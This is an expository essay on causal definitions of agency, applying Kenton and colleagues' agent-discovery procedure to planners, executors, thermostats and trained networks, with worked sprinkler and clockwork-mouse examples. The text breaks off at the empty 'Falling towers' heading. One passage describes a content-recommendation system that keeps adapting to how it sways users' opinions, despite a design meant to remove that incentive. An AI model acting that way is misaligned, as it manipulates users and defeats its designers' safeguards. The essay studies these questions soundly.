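# Causal definitions of agency and the execution of fixed machine-generated plans

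## Fixed plans, interventions and the question of when a system is an agent

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call a system an agent when it behaves as if it were trying to bring about some state of affairs. Some have tried to turn this loose idea into an exact definition, in several cases using the mathematics of cause and effect. Such definitions are hard to apply to plans, especially plans that a machine writes completely in advance and something else then follows exactly.

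Suppose, for example, that on Sunday evening a program on a home computer reads the weather forecast, looks up how much water the lawn needs and writes a sprinkler timetable for the week: twenty minutes at six on Monday morning, nothing on Tuesday or Wednesday, thirty-five minutes at six on Thursday morning, and so on. It sends the timetable to a cheap timer on the garden tap and shuts down. The forecast turns out to be wrong, and on Thursday the sprinklers come on at six in heavy rain.

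On Thursday morning, the timer counts minutes and opens a valve, and nothing that is running responds to the lawn or the weather. But the program scheduled those thirty-five minutes because water keeps grass green, and it would have written a different timetable for a different lawn. Whether the garden contains an agent, and when, depends on the definition of an agent and on where one draws the boundary of the system. One possible answer is that there was an agent for a few seconds on Sunday evening, while the program was choosing the timetable, and that there has been only a timer since.

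People ask whether a system that executes a fixed plan is an agent because of a proposal about highly capable AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that such AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than as a single machine pursuing its own aims in the world. Planning would be one of those tasks. In the worked example, engineering design, a system discusses with people what they want to build, generates candidate designs, simulates and scores them, and returns a proposal with an explanation. Drexler expected direct machine control to prevail where speed is critical, as in missile guidance or financial trading. For slower strategic choices, he argued, people could keep the decision, because a system good enough to decide well can also offer them good options.

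If agency exists only while a plan is being chosen, separating planning from execution is appealing because the capable system only plans, while a simpler one carries out the plan. Drexler conceded that the distinction between adviser and agent "can blur", because an AI adviser still affects the world through the people who take its advice. Deciding whether either system is an agent does not settle how much safety the separation provides.

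### Planners, executors and loops

The Sunday program is the *planner*, the system that chooses the plan. The timer with its valve is the *executor*, which is whatever carries out the plan's steps. A person working down a printed list would also be an executor. The timetable is a *fixed plan*, a complete sequence of actions written before execution begins and not revised during it.

Specialists use the word "plan" more broadly. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, apply it to any collection of actions with a simple structure, including one where the next action depends on what has happened so far. They also think a capable system would run a fixed plan blindly "only in exceptional circumstances". Their example is a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra, who books the long flight ahead but leaves lunch at Milan airport for later.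 The traveller skips lunch for lack of time, then has to rework the end of the journey because a problem in Hong Kong has made the last connection out of Sydney impossible.

The traveller uses *closed-loop execution*, choosing or correcting steps based on observations made along the way. The loop runs from an action to the world, then through an observation to the next action. The sprinkler timer uses *open-loop execution*, carrying out its steps without using any such observation. Adding a probe that withholds water whenever the soil is wet would close the loop.

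Many real systems combine a fixed plan with frequent changes. Ghallab and colleagues describe the port of Bremen, where every imported car goes through the same six steps, from unloading through storage to delivery. A person can write that list by hand once and leave it unchanged. Within those steps, almost all the details change by the hour, as cars arrive damaged or a storage area becomes unavailable. A plan can therefore be fixed at one level of detail while being constantly repaired at another, and people who disagree about whether "the plan" was fixed may just be looking at different levels.

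A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The timer with the probe has a policy of watering at the set hour unless the soil is wet. A fixed plan is also a policy, though a degenerate one, because it prescribes the same actions whatever the system observes. A *frozen policy* does use observations, but its rule no longer changes. The timer responds to wet soil every morning, but the level of wetness at which it responds stays the same even if the grass is dying. A neural network's policy is often frozen too once training ends.

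### Causes, and the rules behind them

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a dot and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. In the garden, arrows run from the timetable and from rainfall to the amount of water on the lawn, and from the amount of water to the greenness of the grass.

The arrows get their meaning from *interventions*. An intervention sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what else changes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to interest mathematicians in the field, gives the example of smoke and fire. Seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not make a fire more likely, because the machine replaces the smoke's usual cause and leaves everything else unchanged. Similarly, pouring water on a lawn will make it greener, but painting the lawn green will not make it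 rain.

An intervention can also change the rule by which a variable depends on its causes. If someone replaces a lawn's grass with a hardier kind, the lawn's greenness still depends on water, but by a different rule. To track such changes, researchers add a *mechanism variable* to the graph, a separate node that represents the rule. When every ordinary variable has one, the mechanism variables form a second level of the graph.

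Agents appear in the causal graph as arrows between mechanism variables. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who turns his sprinkler on because it makes the grass green. One mechanism variable represents his watering policy, and another represents how the grass responds to water. If the grass needs less water, he may well water less, so an arrow runs from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's, while the ordinary arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass. This doesn't require causation backwards in time, because Mr Jones bases his policy on what he already understands about the effects of watering.

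Most causal modelling rules out such arrows because it assumes that mechanisms are independent, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, rain does not fall differently over a lawn that needs less of it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which combines causal graphs with game theory, points out that strategic behaviour routinely breaks this assumption, because decision-makers typically choose their rules based on how the rest of the situation works. A *decision variable* is one whose rule responds to changes in what that variable brings about. Mr Jones's use of the sprinkler is a decision variable, but rainfall is not.

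### Changes before planning and changes after it

Replacing the grass in the garden that has automatic sprinklers changes the timetable only if the planning program has that information when it writes the timetable. If the owner enters the new variety on Sunday afternoon, the program writes a different timetable that evening. If a gardener lays the new turf on Tuesday, the timer keeps delivering the amounts of water that suited the old grass.

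The first change is an *intervention before planning*, a change to the world that the planner knows about when it chooses the plan. The second is an *intervention after planning*, made once the plan is fixed, so it cannot affect the plan. Hammond and colleagues call these "pre-policy" and "post-policy" interventions. To calculate the effect of the first, they alter the problem and then work out what the decision-makers will do. For the second, they work out what the decision-makers will do in the original problem, hold that fixed, and then alter the problem. On the graph, a change before planning acts on the upper storey, where its effects can reach the planner's rule, while a change after planning acts on the ordinary variables, from which no arrow leads back up to the rule.

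The same paper gives a numerical example. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, can go to university before applying to a firm whose automated hiring system sees only the applicant's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

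Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't find out before setting its hiring rule, so the rule doesn't change. If the rule favours graduates, the worker gets 3.5 on average. But the game also has a stable outcome in which nobody goes to university and the firm's rule is to reject any graduate, and under that rule the worker gets −1.5. Suppose instead that a lottery sends half of the workers to university and the firm knows this in advance. A degree then no longer gives information about who works hard, so the firm does best to hire everybody, and the worker gets 4.25 on average.

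Those two scenarios differ in more than what the firm knows, but the payoffs allow a cleaner comparison. Had the firm known beforehand that every worker would be forced to go, it would have earned 0.5 on average by hiring them all and lost 0.5 by rejecting them all. It would therefore have hired them, and the worker would have been certain to get the 3.5. The intervention and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and the bad outcome of −1.5 was possible only because the rule was already in place when news of the intervention would have mattered.

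Hammond and colleagues stress that whether an intervention counts as "before" or "after" planning depends on the information available to the decision-maker, not on the order of events. Suppose the water company announces on Saturday that a hosepipe ban will start on Thursday, and the program takes the announcement into account. The ban counts as an intervention before planning, although it begins days after the timetable is complete. If a dog digs up half the lawn on Saturday and nobody tells the program, the damage counts as an intervention after planning, even though it happened first.

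*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a practical way to tell changes before planning from changes after planning when a planner does the same job repeatedly. A change that holds in every round counts as a change before planning, because the system can learn about it from earlier rounds. A change confined to a single round, after the learning has settled down, counts as a change after planning. For a program that adjusts each week's timetable to the results of previous weeks, permanent new turf would be a change before planning, and a tarpaulin over the lawn for one week would be a change after it.

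The sprinkler timetable cannot respond to changes that come after planning, because a plan that responded would not be fixed. That alone cannot show that no agent is involved. MacDermott and colleagues note that Mr Jones likewise cannot adapt his policy to a change in the grass that comes after the policy is set, but nobody concludes from this that he is not an agent.

He can act differently under the policy he already has. If his policy is to water when the grass looks dry, and a neighbour soaks the lawn, he doesn't water it. Discussions of agency easily confuse doing something different under the same rule with having a different rule. The timer with the soil probe can do only the first. The Sunday program can do the second while it runs, because it chooses the timetable based on what the watering will do. The plain timer on the tap, which by Thursday is the only thing in the garden still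 operating, can do neither.

### Two families of definition

Under the first family of definitions, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The leading example is the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues. Under the second, a system is an agent to the extent that a goal explains its actual behaviour. Orseau and colleagues made this precise in 2018 by measuring how much a goal shortens the description of that behaviour. The second family measures *goal-directedness*, which is how well behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

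The two require different evidence. Applying the first means changing what the watering does and seeing whether the timetable changes too, or at least knowing the machinery well enough to be sure how that experiment would turn out. For the second, a log of when the valve opened and a record of the weather might be enough, even if the person reading them doesn't know that a program wrote the timetable.

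## A mouse on ice: the causal test applied to a planner and its executor

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They wanted to separate acting for a reason from doing the right thing by accident. By this definition, a company that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers became less sensitive to price and the company found out. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, since its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

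The company has to find out about the change, though the short definition does not say so. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and states this condition explicitly, saying that an agent would adapt if it were "aware" that its decisions had different effects. The paper also lists three abilities that agency requires: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and changing behaviour when that representation changes, so that the system keeps performing well. Kenton and colleagues' test does not involve checking whether a system has internal representations. That may make little practical difference, since MacDermott and colleagues mention a result that adaptation requires a causal model.

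### The live mouse

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Finding the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth 0.

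A mouse that chooses "right" can find the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance of finding the cheese is 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses "left".

In the causal graph, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another runs from its position to whether it finds the cheese. Each of these three variables has a mechanism variable. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for finding the cheese is the odds of the cheese being on each side.

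If the cheese odds reverse and the mouse knows it, the mouse does best to choose left. The same is true if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side three times out of four, because choosing left will then usually take it right. If both changes happen, it should go back to choosing right. The mouse's rule therefore responds to both the ice and the cheese odds, so the graph has an arrow from each to the rule.

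### Finding the arrows by experiment

The arrows are easy to see in a story about a mouse. For less transparent systems, Kenton and colleagues propose finding them by experiment, with a procedure they call leave-one-out discovery. To learn whether one variable directly affects another, an experimenter sets every other variable from outside and holds it fixed, then changes the first variable and watches the second. If the second responds under at least one setting of the others, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. Effects that run through a third variable don't show up, because that variable is held fixed. With the mouse's position fixed, for example, its choice makes no difference to whether it finds the cheese, so no arrow runs from the choice to the cheese.

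The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanism variables. The resulting graph must have exactly one mechanism variable acting on each ordinary variable, and no ordinary variable acting on a mechanism variable. Otherwise the procedure stops with an error.

An arrow between two mechanisms shows that one rule responds to another, but not what the response is for. The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese odds, though it presumably doesn't care about ice. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out *terminal* arrows, which mark the things a system values for their own sake. An arrow must pass two tests to count as terminal.

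In the first test, the experimenter removes the further effects of whatever has changed. The ice affects the mouse's position, which normally affects whether the mouse finds the cheese. Suppose the experimenter instead gives out cheese by coin toss, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse knows this. Its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so its rule stops responding to the ice, and the arrow from the ice fails the test. The arrow from the cheese odds passes because nothing else in the graph depends on finding the cheese, so there are no further effects to remove.

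In the second test, the experimenter removes the effects of the mouse's choice, for instance by making its position random. The mouse then has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves. If its rule still changed, the change could not be for the sake of the choice's effects, and the experimenter would remove the arrow from the list. The mouse's rule does stop changing, so the arrow from the cheese odds passes this test too. Both tests work only if the mouse knows what the experimenter has done, so they are interventions before planning.

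A second procedure then classifies the variables. A variable is a decision variable if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism. It is a *utility variable*, something that an agent values for itself, if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. All other variables are *chance variables*. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The live mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from the cheese odds to the mouse's rule, so the mouse's choice is a decision variable, finding the cheese is a utility variable, and the mouse's position is a chance variable. A graph with no terminal arrows contains no agents.

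### A clockwork mouse with a written plan

The live mouse chooses and moves in a single step, so that example can't show what happens when planning and execution are separate. The variation below is new, but it uses the probabilities from Kenton and colleagues' paper.

Replace the live mouse with a clockwork one. A planner writes "left" or "right" on a card and feeds the card into the mouse, which moves in the direction on the card without sensing anything. Call the plan on the card P and the executed move A. The move affects the mouse's position, X, which affects whether it finds the cheese, U. The ordinary part of the graph is now a chain:

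P → A → X → U

The mechanism variable for P is the planner's rule for choosing what to write, and the one for A is the mouse's wiring, which for now makes A a copy of P. The ice and the cheese odds work as before, and the planner's goal is for the mouse to find the cheese.

When the cheese is probably on the right, the planner writes "right" and the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.70, just as the live mouse did. Now suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9. If the planner knows this before writing the card, it writes "left", and the chance of success is again 0.70. If the cheese moves after the planner has written the card, the plan is still "right". The mouse can then succeed by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075) or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225), so its chance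 of success is 0.30.

Now the cheese is back on the right and the wiring is reversed, so that "left" on the card makes the mouse go right. A planner that knows about the new wiring writes "left". The mouse goes right, as it did in the beginning, and finds the cheese with probability 0.70. Someone watching only the mouse would see no change, although the plan is now the opposite. The planner chose each word for the movement it would produce. If someone instead reverses the original wiring after the planner has written "right", the mouse goes left and its chance of finding the cheese falls to 0.30.

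A short formula covers all these cases. Let *r* be the probability that the mouse moves in the direction on the card, *p* the probability that it ends up on the side it moves towards, and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. The plan "right" then finds the cheese with probability

½ + ½(2*r* − 1)(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

and "left" finds it with 1 minus that. At the start, *r* is 1, *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.9, which gives 0.70. Reversing the wiring, the ice or the cheese changes the sign of one bracket, so one reversal makes "left" the better plan and two reversals cancel out.

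MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how effectively an agent adapts by comparing its performance with and without an intervention. By that measure, the planner adapts perfectly to either change if it has information about the change beforehand, and loses 0.40 if it doesn't.

### What the procedure finds

The clockwork mouse's graph has eight variables, four ordinary and four mechanism variables, which makes 56 ordered pairs to check. Even if each variable had only two possible values, the six variables outside a given pair could take 64 combinations, so a full search could need 3,584 comparisons. Reasoning through the results is quicker here.

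The experimenter finds only the three arrows of the chain among the ordinary variables. For example, changing the card while holding the move fixed does not affect the mouse's position. Each mechanism variable also affects its own ordinary variable.

The planner's rule responds to all three of the other mechanisms. With the ice and the cheese odds held fixed, reversing the wiring changes what the planner writes. Reversing the ice or the cheese odds alone does the same. No arrow runs in the other direction, into the wiring. If the experimenter holds the planner's rule fixed and moves the cheese, the mouse goes on copying the card. (This assumes that nobody rewires the mouse to suit. Kenton and colleagues' answer for a thermostat changes if one counts the people who designed it, and the same could apply to the wiring.)

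The next step is to find which of the three arrows into the planner's rule are terminal. The wiring affects the mouse's move, but if the move no longer affects where the mouse ends up, the planner has no reason to respond to the wiring, so that arrow is not terminal. The arrow from the ice isn't terminal either, because the ice affects the mouse's position, and the planner has no reason to respond to the ice if finding the cheese no longer depends on position. The arrow from the cheese odds passes this first test because finding the cheese has no further effects in the graph. It also passes the second test, because if the mouse ignores the card, the planner gains nothing by changing what it writes, and its rule stops responding to the cheese odds.

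So the graph has one terminal arrow, from the cheese odds to the planner's rule. P is a decision variable and U is a utility variable, and together they make up one agent. A and X are chance variables. The procedure classifies the mouse's executed move the same way as its slide across the ice, as something that happens between the agent's decision and the outcome it wants.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similarly structured system, in which a human can override a machine's decisions. They treat the machine's decision and what actually happens as separate variables, the second being a chance variable. They find an arrow from the override rule to the machine's decision rule, because a machine that ignored what would happen to its commands would generally do worse. Reversed wiring is a crude form of override, and the planner responds to it for the same reason.

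### An executor with its own reasons

Another of Kenton and colleagues' examples illustrates how an executor can follow orders and still make decisions. In an "actor-critic" system, the critic scores each possible action by its expected reward, and the actor uses those scores to pick an action. The critic's goal is for its scores to match the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's only goal as following the critic's advice, so the actor's utility is the score of the action it picks.

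If the effects of actions on the world change, the critic's rule responds directly. The actor's rule responds only because the critic's scores have changed. In that respect the actor resembles the clockwork mouse. But the actor has its own utility, and its rule responds to changes in that utility, so the procedure classifies its choice as a decision and counts the actor and the critic as two agents.

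The executor would also be an agent if a person replaced the clockwork mouse and earned a bonus for going where the card directed. If the bonus instead rewarded disobedience, the person would start disobeying. Adding the bonus to the graph gives A an incoming terminal arrow, which makes A a decision by a second agent whose goal differs from the planner's. Changing the reward for obedience would not change the clockwork's wiring.

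Misidentifying the agents in a system can spoil an analysis of what the system is trying to do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out to Kenton and colleagues that one apparently reasonable graph of an actor-critic system doesn't treat the actor as a decision-maker. Analysing the remaining agent alone would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. A coarser graph that leaves out the critic's scores avoids the mistake by treating the whole system as a single agent. The components influence the world by acting together, whether one counts them as two agents or one.

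### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two procedures recover the correct graph, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities. In the abstract of the journal version, which appears as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, they say that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

The first assumption is that each agent has at least one decision that affects one of its own utilities, and that the connections between decisions and utilities distinguish one agent from another. Kenton and colleagues give two examples where this fails. In the first, a human and a robot share the same utility, and the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent. It would do the same with a planner and an executor that both made decisions in order to find the cheese. In the second, an agent's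 decision can affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy. The procedure labels that decision a matter of chance and does not identify the agent.

Second, every agent must choose the best available policy in every situation, including those that the experimenter creates. Real planners often settle for less. Hammond and colleagues allow for agents that accept any policy within some margin of the best, but a weak experiment can fail to detect such an agent. If the experimenter moves the cheese from right to left, a planner that keeps writing "right" loses only 0.40, so a planner that tolerated losses of that size might not change what it writes. If the experimenter also removed the ice and made the cheese's location certain, the planner would lose the full 1 by writing the wrong word.

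Kenton and colleagues' third assumption is that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good policies and always picks the first. If the ice sends the mouse to either side with equal probability, "left" and "right" are equally good plans. Without this assumption, a planner could switch between them for no reason, which might look as though it were responding to something.

The fourth assumption is that only decision variables have terminal arrows into their mechanisms. The proof uses it to rule out false positives, but it comes close to assuming what the procedure is supposed to establish. The procedure would wrongly report a decision if some mechanism adapted to its consequences without being anyone's decision rule, and the assumption excludes such mechanisms by stipulation.

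Finally, the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes through any deterministic rule. For example, they must be able to make the ice perfectly safe, reverse the wiring or put the cheese wherever the card indicates. This is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

If these assumptions are too strong, the procedure will still find a decision under four conditions, though it may also report decisions that aren't there. The graph must include the agent's goal or a variable on the way to it. That variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent's policy must be able to respond to those changes.

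The last two conditions are easy to break when testing a planner. An experimenter who reduced the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no change in the plan, because "right" would still succeed with probability 0.55. Someone who arrived after the planner had written the card could reverse the cheese, the ice and the wiring without changing the plan. They would find no decision in the system, but only because they intervened too late.

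### What counts as a policy?

In a comment on the article by Kenton and colleagues that introduced the paper online, Ryan Carey, a co-author of Hammond and colleagues' paper, raised a more basic difficulty. The procedure needs someone to have already divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Carey wrote that for a physical system it is unclear what counts as a policy, or which of a policy's causes represent the agent's influence on the world, and doubted that these questions had objectively right answers. On that view, the definition is useful mainly because it shows how hard agents are to identify.

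Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repetition can supply the division. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between several options and receives a reward for each choice. Its rule in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. One can leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, drawing a direct arrow from how rewards work to the second round's rule, and then merge the two rounds into one. What holds across rounds becomes a mechanism, and what happens within a single round becomes an ordinary variable.

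This works less well for a plan that a machine writes once and carries out once, because there is no second round. But if the planner is software, someone can often run it again with a different description of the ice, the wiring or the cheese. The clockwork mouse is a harder case. We could treat the card as an ordinary variable, as above, or as the mouse's policy, since a fixed plan is a policy that ignores observations. The physical facts are the same either way, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are included in the model.

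Everitt added that the work's main value was in clarifying concepts, and that whether practical discovery algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant". The concepts are enough to analyze the clockwork mouse, since we can see without running 3,584 comparisons that the cheese affects the planner's choice but not the wiring.

### A planner that foresees some changes and not others

A planner can respond to a change without being told about it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop content-recommendation systems from nudging people towards extreme views, which may make their clicks easier to predict. Designers would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. This was meant to remove any incentive for the system to change users' opinions.

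But designers often build such a model from past clicks. If people start reacting differently to recommendations, the data change, which changes the model's predictions and then the recommendations, so the system still adapts to how it influences people. Likewise, a planner that chose the clockwork mouse's plans using a model fitted to old runs would respond to changes in the ice that showed up in the data, but miss any later changes.

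Most planners are in this mixed position, but earlier work on causal games assumed that an intervention was visible either to every agent or to none, where "visible" means that the agent has a chance to adapt its policy to the intervention. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) let each agent respond to its own set of interventions. In the job market from Hammond and colleagues' paper, for instance, the worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm might have new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed to the worker.

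To work out what happens, Mishra and colleagues arrange the interventions in a sequence. For each agent, the modelled world at some point in the sequence is exactly the one that agent sees. They calculate the agent's policy at that point, fix it, and apply the remaining changes. If two agents know about different changes, the sequence can apply the first agent's changes, undo them, and then apply the second's. Mishra and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence always exists. The two extremes are intervening before planning, when the agent sees every change, and intervening after planning, when it sees none.

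Suppose that both the cheese and the wiring are going to be different from usual. The cheese will be on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse will go in the opposite direction to the one on the card. The planner may foresee both changes, one of them or neither:

| Changes the planner foresees | Plan | Mouse's move | Chance of finding the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and wiring | Right | Left | 0.70 |
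| Cheese only | Left | Right | 0.30 |
| Wiring only | Left | Right | 0.30 |
| Neither | Right | Left | 0.70 |

A planner that foresees neither change does as well as one that foresees both, and better than one that foresees only one. The planner that foresees neither succeeds by luck, because its two mistakes cancel out. A record of the plan, the move and the result would look the same for it as for the planner that foresees both. Telling them apart requires changing the cheese and the wiring separately and seeing which changes affect the plan.

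Mishra and colleagues assign visibility to agents rather than to individual decisions. This makes no difference for a planner that writes one plan. If the planner learned more and then wrote a second plan, we could fit it into their scheme by treating it as two agents, one for each state of knowledge. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would then merge the two back into one agent, since they would share a goal.

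An agent can also respond to a change that never happens. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Alice reasons the same way whether the offer is real or is withdrawn after she has chosen her policy. A planner that wrongly believes the cheese has moved will write "left" and reduce its chance of success to 0.30. This mistake doesn't count against its being an agent, because it chose the plan for the effects it expected.

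Fixing a plan can change what other agents do. Mishra and colleagues represent a commitment as an intervention that sets an agent's decision rule before the game begins. In their example, a leader chooses between T and B, and a follower chooses between L and R. The leader gets 1 more from T than from B whatever the follower does, so without a commitment it plays T. The follower's best response to T is L, and the leader gets 2.

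If the leader instead commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower does better with R, and the leader gets 3. Committing to an even chance of T or B gives the leader 3.5 on average. But if the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still expects T and plays L. The leader then gets only 1 by the payoffs in the paper's calculations, although the text gives 2. The leader therefore gains from fixing its plan only if the follower learns of it before choosing a policy.

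## A heating timer, a thermostat and a trained network

The clockwork mouse's wiring stays the same wherever the cheese is, so the mouse fails the causal test for agency while it carries out its plan. Most machines that people build to achieve things would fail for the same reason. A thermostat's rule stays the same whatever the heater does, and a typical neural network's rule no longer changes after training. The argument may be too broad, since it excludes all of these machines.

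The word "adapts" can mean either responding to the state of the world under a fixed rule, as the sprinkler timer with the soil probe does, or revising the rule. A driver who learns to press the right-hand pedal to stop, after a mechanic has swapped the pedals, is revising a rule because the same actions now have different effects.

### A room at 17 degrees

Suppose a well-insulated room is at 17°C, its owner wants it at 20°C, and the heater adds one degree an hour. The owner could set a timer to run the heater for three hours, or install a thermostat that keeps the heater on whenever the room is below 20°C. Either way, the room reaches 20°C after three hours.

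If someone opens a window for a few minutes and the room loses two degrees, the timer still switches the heater off after three hours, leaving the room at 18 degrees. The thermostat keeps the heater on for two more hours, until the room reaches 20. Because the timer executes a fixed plan, opening the window can't change what it does.

Now suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room by one degree an hour. The timer brings the room down to 14 degrees and then switches the heater off. The thermostat switches the heater on because the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. After six hours the room is at 11 degrees and still cooling. The thermostat now does worse than the timer because of the same feedback that let it compensate for the window.

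A weak heater is a less obvious case. If it adds only half a degree an hour, the timer stops with the room at 18.5 degrees, while the thermostat runs for six hours and reaches 20. The thermostat has behaved differently because heating had a different effect, but its rule is still to heat whenever the room is below 20. It is therefore an agent if that means a system that would *behave* differently if its actions had different effects, but not if it means one that would change its *policy*. Kenton and colleagues use the stricter definition, based on policy.

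The table gives the room's final temperature in each case. In the last column, the owner knows about the change in advance and so sets the timer to five hours for the window, six for the weak heater, and zero for the heater that cools.

| Change | Timer set for three hours | Thermostat | Timer set by an owner who knows of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Window lets out two degrees | 18 | 20 | 20 |
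| Heater works at half strength | 18.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Heater cools instead of heating | 14 | Keeps falling | 17 |

The informed owner never does worse than the thermostat, despite using the timer, which is a cruder device. But the owner has to know about the window before anyone opens it, while the thermostat works without that information.

### Counting the designers

Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent because it would not adapt to the rewired heater. However, its designers would probably have made a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

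They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The resulting policy is frozen and in general does not count as one.

A fixed plan fits the same pattern, with the planner in the role of the designers or the training process. The running plan fails the test, but not because it ignores observations, since a frozen policy that reads a thousand sensors every second also fails.

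One could also conclude that the definition is too strict. A trained network might steer a legged robot across rubble and right it after every slip. Anyone in the robot's way would be wise to treat it as an agent, so it seems odd to say that the real agent was a training process that ended last year. Roman Leventov made a related objection in a comment on the online article by Kenton and colleagues. He thought most readers have a strong intuition that agents are physical systems, and would find it highly counterintuitive to count a system and its creation process as one thing.

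Including the creation process also makes the definition very broad. In the same discussion, Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that evolution in another kind of world would have given people other reflexes. He therefore traced the decision back to evolution, and compared the reflex to a thermostat, which "inherits its agency" from the people who designed it. By the same reasoning, a wooden doorstop inherits agency too, since the carpenter would have cut it thicker for a bigger gap. Almost any manufactured object forms an agent together with its maker, so we learn very little about a particular object from knowing that it does.

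Everitt was interested in a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts half-developed.

The definition is strict, but it identifies something real, the point at which an action's effects shape the choice of that action. For a thermostat, that point comes during its design. A system that isn't an agent by this definition can still be harmful or hard to deflect. The thermostat gets the room to 20 degrees despite open windows and a failing heater, and the timer doesn't, yet the definition classes neither as an agent. Older definitions based on feedback distinguish the two.

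Creation processes also differ in how soon they can act again. MacDermott and colleagues treat the speed of adaptation as one measure of agency, and use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of agents. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. On this view agency comes in degrees, and the thermostat is an agent to a lesser degree than a fish.

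Fixed plans differ from most frozen policies in how quickly they can be replaced. Retraining a large network can take months, but a program that writes heating timetables can write a new one in seconds. The timer cannot adapt to a rewired heater on its own, but if the program receives information about the rewiring and writes a new timetable every evening, the two together can adapt by the next day.

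### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Psychologists have long used experiments to distinguish behaviour that depends on its current consequences from behaviour that persists because of past ones. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on learning, describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food worthless to it. In classical versions, they do this by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride, according to another review, *Navigation through the complex world* (2023). Psychologists call the rat's behaviour goal-directed if it then presses the lever less, and habitual if it carries on pressing.

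Rats tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Habits may be harder to create in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people by training them far more than the task required.

Changing the value of the food is like changing what the mouse on the ice gets from the cheese. Experimenters can also change what the action does, as the electrician did to the heater. *Navigation through the complex world* covers a task in which an animal is rewarded for turning left until, without any signal, the reward switches to right turns or to alternating between the two. Behaviour that changes in response counts as goal-directed.

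A habit is much like a frozen policy, because consequences shaped it but no longer affect it. Yet few people would say that an overtrained rat has stopped being an agent. The rest of its behaviour still adapts, and the habit would presumably fade if the rat kept pressing a lever for food that made it ill. The label "not an agent" therefore seems to fit a single behaviour better than a whole animal. For a trained network, the corresponding question is whether it contains anything that can override its habits.

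### Falling towers

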